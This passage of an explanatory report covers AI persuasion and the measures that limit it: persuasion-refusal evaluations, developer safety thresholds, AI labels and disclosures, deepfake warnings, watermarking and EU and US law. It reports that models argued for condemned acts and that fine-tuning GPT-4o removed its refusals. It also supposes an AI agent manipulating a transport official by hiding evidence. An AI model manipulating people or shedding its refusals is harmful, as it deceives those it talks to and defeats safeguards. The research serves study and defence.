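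That person must also be able to help. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to be the official who approves bus routes. The essay guesses that more typical people will become susceptible as models improve, but it offers no evidence. It also predicts that the heads of AI companies will be early targets because they control so much and are inclined to think well of their own systems. This is speculation too, but it identifies people for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

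### What would favour each side

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, alongside defences against them, and to make public reasoning somewhat worse without ruining it. He gave a 5% chance that harm from these tools was a more important problem than AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers could now reduce that uncertainty with several kinds of observation.

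| Observation | Would favour much stronger persuasion | Would favour a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| New models writing at human speed and length | They clearly beat coached debaters | They still only tie |
| Opinion six months after a conversation | The remaining effect grows with each generation of models | It stays at a point or two |
| Decisions people care about, such as changing a pension | Many act against a firm preference | Effects appear mainly where people had little preference |
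| Advice from an assistant people have used for years | They follow it much more than a new assistant's | They treat both alike |
| People with an independent AI adviser | The persuader's effect survives | Most of it disappears |
| Agents whose requests someone has refused | Newer agents reverse more of the refusals | The share stays the same |

Companies that run agents could already use their own records to count how often people agree to something they first refused. They would also have to check why each person changed their mind, because the count would include both legitimate persuasion and manipulation. The transport officer might approve the bus route because the agent found better passenger figures, which would be a success for everyone, or because it hid the survey that supported her doubts, which would be manipulation.

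## What limits AI persuasion: refusals, labels, warnings and law

The earliest way to stop a manipulative message is for the model to refuse to write it. Kowal and colleagues measured how often models refuse instructions to persuade. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial subjects, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture or mass murder.

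In each test, the researchers tell a model to convince a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts at 20 or less out of 100. Another model judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, meaning that its apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The judging model agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of sampled replies. Because the users are simulated, the test measures what models will write but not whether people would believe it.

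Every model argued for the harmless facts and opinions. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused any requests on controversial subjects or on weakening human control. o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused to argue for the condemned acts, but Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in about 30% of those cases. GPT-4o tried in most of them, and its rate stayed between 56% and 74% when the researchers changed which models played the user and the judge.

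GPT-4o was much stricter when the simulated user asked for help carrying out the same acts, refusing all 100 requests. OpenAI had presumably trained it to recognise someone planning a crime, and an instruction to change another person's opinion looks different.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still vary. Of the four recent models tested in the 2026 conspiracy experiments, only GPT-5.2 mostly resisted.

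Refusals are also easy to remove. Developers create them through post-training, which adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, so further training can undo them. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for customising models, getting past the company's checks on training data. The share of requests GPT-4o refused in each group of condemned acts fell from between 9% and 39% to at most 2%.

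OpenAI can tighten its checks or close a customer's account, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Those people can also retrain it on their own machines.

Even refusals that nobody could remove would not prevent most of the persuasion described in earlier sections, because few people would want a model to refuse requests such as arguing for a higher minimum wage.

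### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Some developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and graded each from low to critical. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories, and persuasion is no longer one of them.

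OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations into misuse. The revised framework is for new risks of severe harm, and one of its criteria is that the harm would be sudden or irreversible. A gradual shift in public opinion fits that criterion poorly. But these other measures mostly control what customers do with a finished model, and they do not commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before release.

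Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI's framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular use. That change matters for persuasion too, because the model that lost its refusals in Kowal and colleagues' test was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, as was the reward model that made a small Llama as persuasive as much larger models.

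Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. The company kept it in version 3.1 of the framework, published the next month, but a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

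Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse. Its misalignment levels cover stealth, a model's awareness of its own situation, and automated AI research. An agent that manipulated an official to finish an ordinary task would therefore not clearly fall under either category. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has concentrated on weapons and automated AI research and has not had a threshold for persuasion.

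### Labels that identify AI

A label is meant to change how people receive a message without changing the message itself. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers randomly assigned readers to be told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

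The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label had an effect of 0.1 points, with an uncertainty interval of −1.7 to 2.0. According to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026), 92% of participants said they believed their label, so disbelief does not explain the small effect. Older people, however, responded less to messages labelled as written by AI than to those labelled as written by a human expert.

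Other experiments have found that people rate arguments lower when they are told an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a person. But that experiment measured people's opinions of the arguments, and someone can call an argument weak and still change her mind because of it. Comparing an AI label with a human one also exaggerates the effect of a labelling law, because most human writing carries no label.

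Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had strong views about, and the messages relied on evidence and logic. A label might matter more on a message that depends on trust in the speaker, such as a personal story.

### Disclosing the aim

People who talk to a chatbot usually know what it is, so they learn little from an AI label. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared such a label with a fuller disclosure (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 British adults to talk to a chatbot running on a recent OpenAI model. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, using the information instructions from the 19-model study. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for,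 its method and the order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

The disclosure worked even though people who saw it kept talking to the chatbot. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. But the experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal would make most people suspicious, and a campaign that stated its aim openly might lose less of its effect when labelled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices, and that the notices rely on the honesty of the organisations that write them.

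People are also harder to persuade when they have a reason to distrust the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to persuade each person of the economists' view and to stay truthful.

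Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points after the stronger warning. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28%, with an uncertainty interval of 16% to 40%, and the milder one cut it by 23%. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more.

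This result is less reassuring than the one for disclosure, because the model was giving people accurate information and the warning made them less likely to correct their mistakes. The warning also didn't have to be true to work. Republicans read that the model leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, though both talked to the same model, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how well the warning worked. A politician could use such a warning to make supporters less likely to accept inconvenient facts.

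Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel they had been in with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been right or more willing to apologise.

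The study does not rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. The uncertainty intervals for the two flattery warnings' effects on how right people felt extend to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations in the hoped-for direction.

These results may mean that a warning works only if it gives people information they can use. Telling people that an argument comes from AI gives them no reason to doubt it, and most of them already know. If they know which conclusion a chatbot is arguing for, they can look for what it has left out. A warning that a chatbot may flatter them is less useful, because they still have to decide whether it is doing so now and may prefer to think it isn't. The warnings that failed with biased writing suggestions had the same weakness. In the experiment with sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues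 suggest that people found the full explanation they received afterwards more informative than the labels they saw while choosing.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A warning on a deepfake should be easier to act on, since a fabricated confession isn't evidence of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with videos of two fictional people. In one, a local official admits to taking a bribe, and in the other, a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. They also filmed genuine versions with actors. The table gives the share of people who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

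| Video and warning | Bribe | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, with a warning that it was fake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine video, with a false warning that it was fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |

When background noise hid the bribery confession, only 10.4% of participants judged the official guilty on the basis of the video. Against that baseline, the warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Some people did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining influence. Across three experiments, 45% to 54% of people who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video.

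These groups were small, with 34 to 60 people in each cell of the table. The story was also invented, so participants may have treated the video as a clue to the plot and judged the character guilty even if they knew the story was fiction.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, got a similar result in two experiments with 1,250 people each. The video showed a deepfake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Even a warning combined with a voiceover mentioning the witness's fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect. They suggest this is because people dislike unexplained events, and those who discard the accusation have no other suspect for the crash.

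Those politicians and witnesses were also fictional, but PsyPost reports similar results from a study of deepfakes of real politicians. Fact-checks did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations, and general media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect.

False warnings also discredited genuine footage, at least in the bribery case. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings about deepfakes because the ones they used also made people less willing to rely on the genuine video.

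### Signed records and watermarks

Platforms can only label deepfakes they have identified, and neither people nor detection software can yet identify new ones reliably. Two other methods record a file's origin when the file is created.

One kind of label is a signed record. A camera or AI generator calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It stores the fingerprint with a note of how the file was made, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the file since it was signed. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip such records from uploads, so a missing record proves little. A valid record shows who signed the file, but the contents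 can still be false, for example if a signing camera photographed a screen showing a deepfake.

The second method is a watermark, which is part of the content itself. An image generator can alter pixels in a pattern too faint to see. With text, a program can use a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in half before each new word, and make the model slightly favour one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words. In ordinary text about half of them would be favoured, so for n words the count's distance from chance, in standard deviations, is:

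z = (favoured words − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

Suppose 65% of the words in a watermarked text are favoured. A 200-word article would then have 130 favoured words, giving a z-score of 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked article in 10,000 would score that high by chance. A 20-word social media post would have 13 favoured words and a z-score of only 1.3, and about one unmarked post in eight would score at least that high. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. If another model rewrites the article and the favoured share falls to 53%, the z-score falls to 0.8.

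Both methods work only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. Someone with an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. When a mark does survive, it is usually used to label the content "AI-generated", which does little to make a written argument less persuasive.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closest to banning manipulation itself. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people made vulnerable by their age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

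Article 5's ban applies only when there is both process harm and outcome harm, as defined in the first section. A chatbot that talks a shopper into a sponsored $7 book may well manipulate her, but the harm is too small for the ban to apply. One that manipulates her into a ruinous investment might break the law. An accurate argument that leaves people free to reason is outside the ban, however many it persuades.

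Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and anyone who deploys a deepfake to disclose it. The chatbot rule requires the kind of label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which does not cover chatbots. Under that regulation, ads must name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to choose an audience, explain how.

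The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code and so agreed to assess this risk, which it no longer tracks in its own framework.

American rules differ by state and must comply with the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, including much that is false. More than 20 states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and most require a label or restrict deceptive fakes close to a vote. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws after a challenge by several plaintiffs, including a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement. The judge found that one law, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content, conflicted with the federal statute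 that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He found that the other, which restricted people who distributed such content, violated the First Amendment.

Laws that require a chatbot to identify itself restrict speech less. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot online to influence a vote or a sale while deliberately misleading the other person into thinking it is human. A newer California law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a user could reasonably be misled. But CBS News reports that in most states a campaign does not have to tell voters they are texting with AI. Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia said it told them anyway.

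The table shows how far each rule covers truthful persuasion and agentic persuasion.

| Rule | Truthful persuasion | Agentic persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if the technique is manipulative and significant harm is likely | Possibly, because a harmful effect can be enough without a harmful objective |
| AI Act, Article 50, chatbots | Yes, but people only have to know that it is AI | Yes, with the same limit |
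| AI Act, Article 50, deepfakes | Only if the message uses a deepfake | Whoever deploys the agent would have to disclose the fake |
| EU code of practice | Only if it distorts beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in important decisions | Yes, as part of assessing the model |
| State laws on election deepfakes | No | Rarely, since many require a person to act knowingly |
| California's 2019 bot law | Yes, if the bot hides what it is | Doubtful, since it requires an intent to mislead |

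Article 5 is hard to apply to AI agents because it prohibits "purposefully" manipulative techniques. If an AI agent working for a city council misleads a transport officer to get a bus route approved, manipulation may not have been the council's purpose, and a court would have to decide whose purpose counts.

An agent's aim is also harder to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's instructions because they contained the goal. An agent's instructions might say only that the bus service should run by September. The agent could still tell the officer whom it works for and what it needs her to approve, which would give her a reason to check its passenger figures. None of the rules in the table clearly requires this disclosure.
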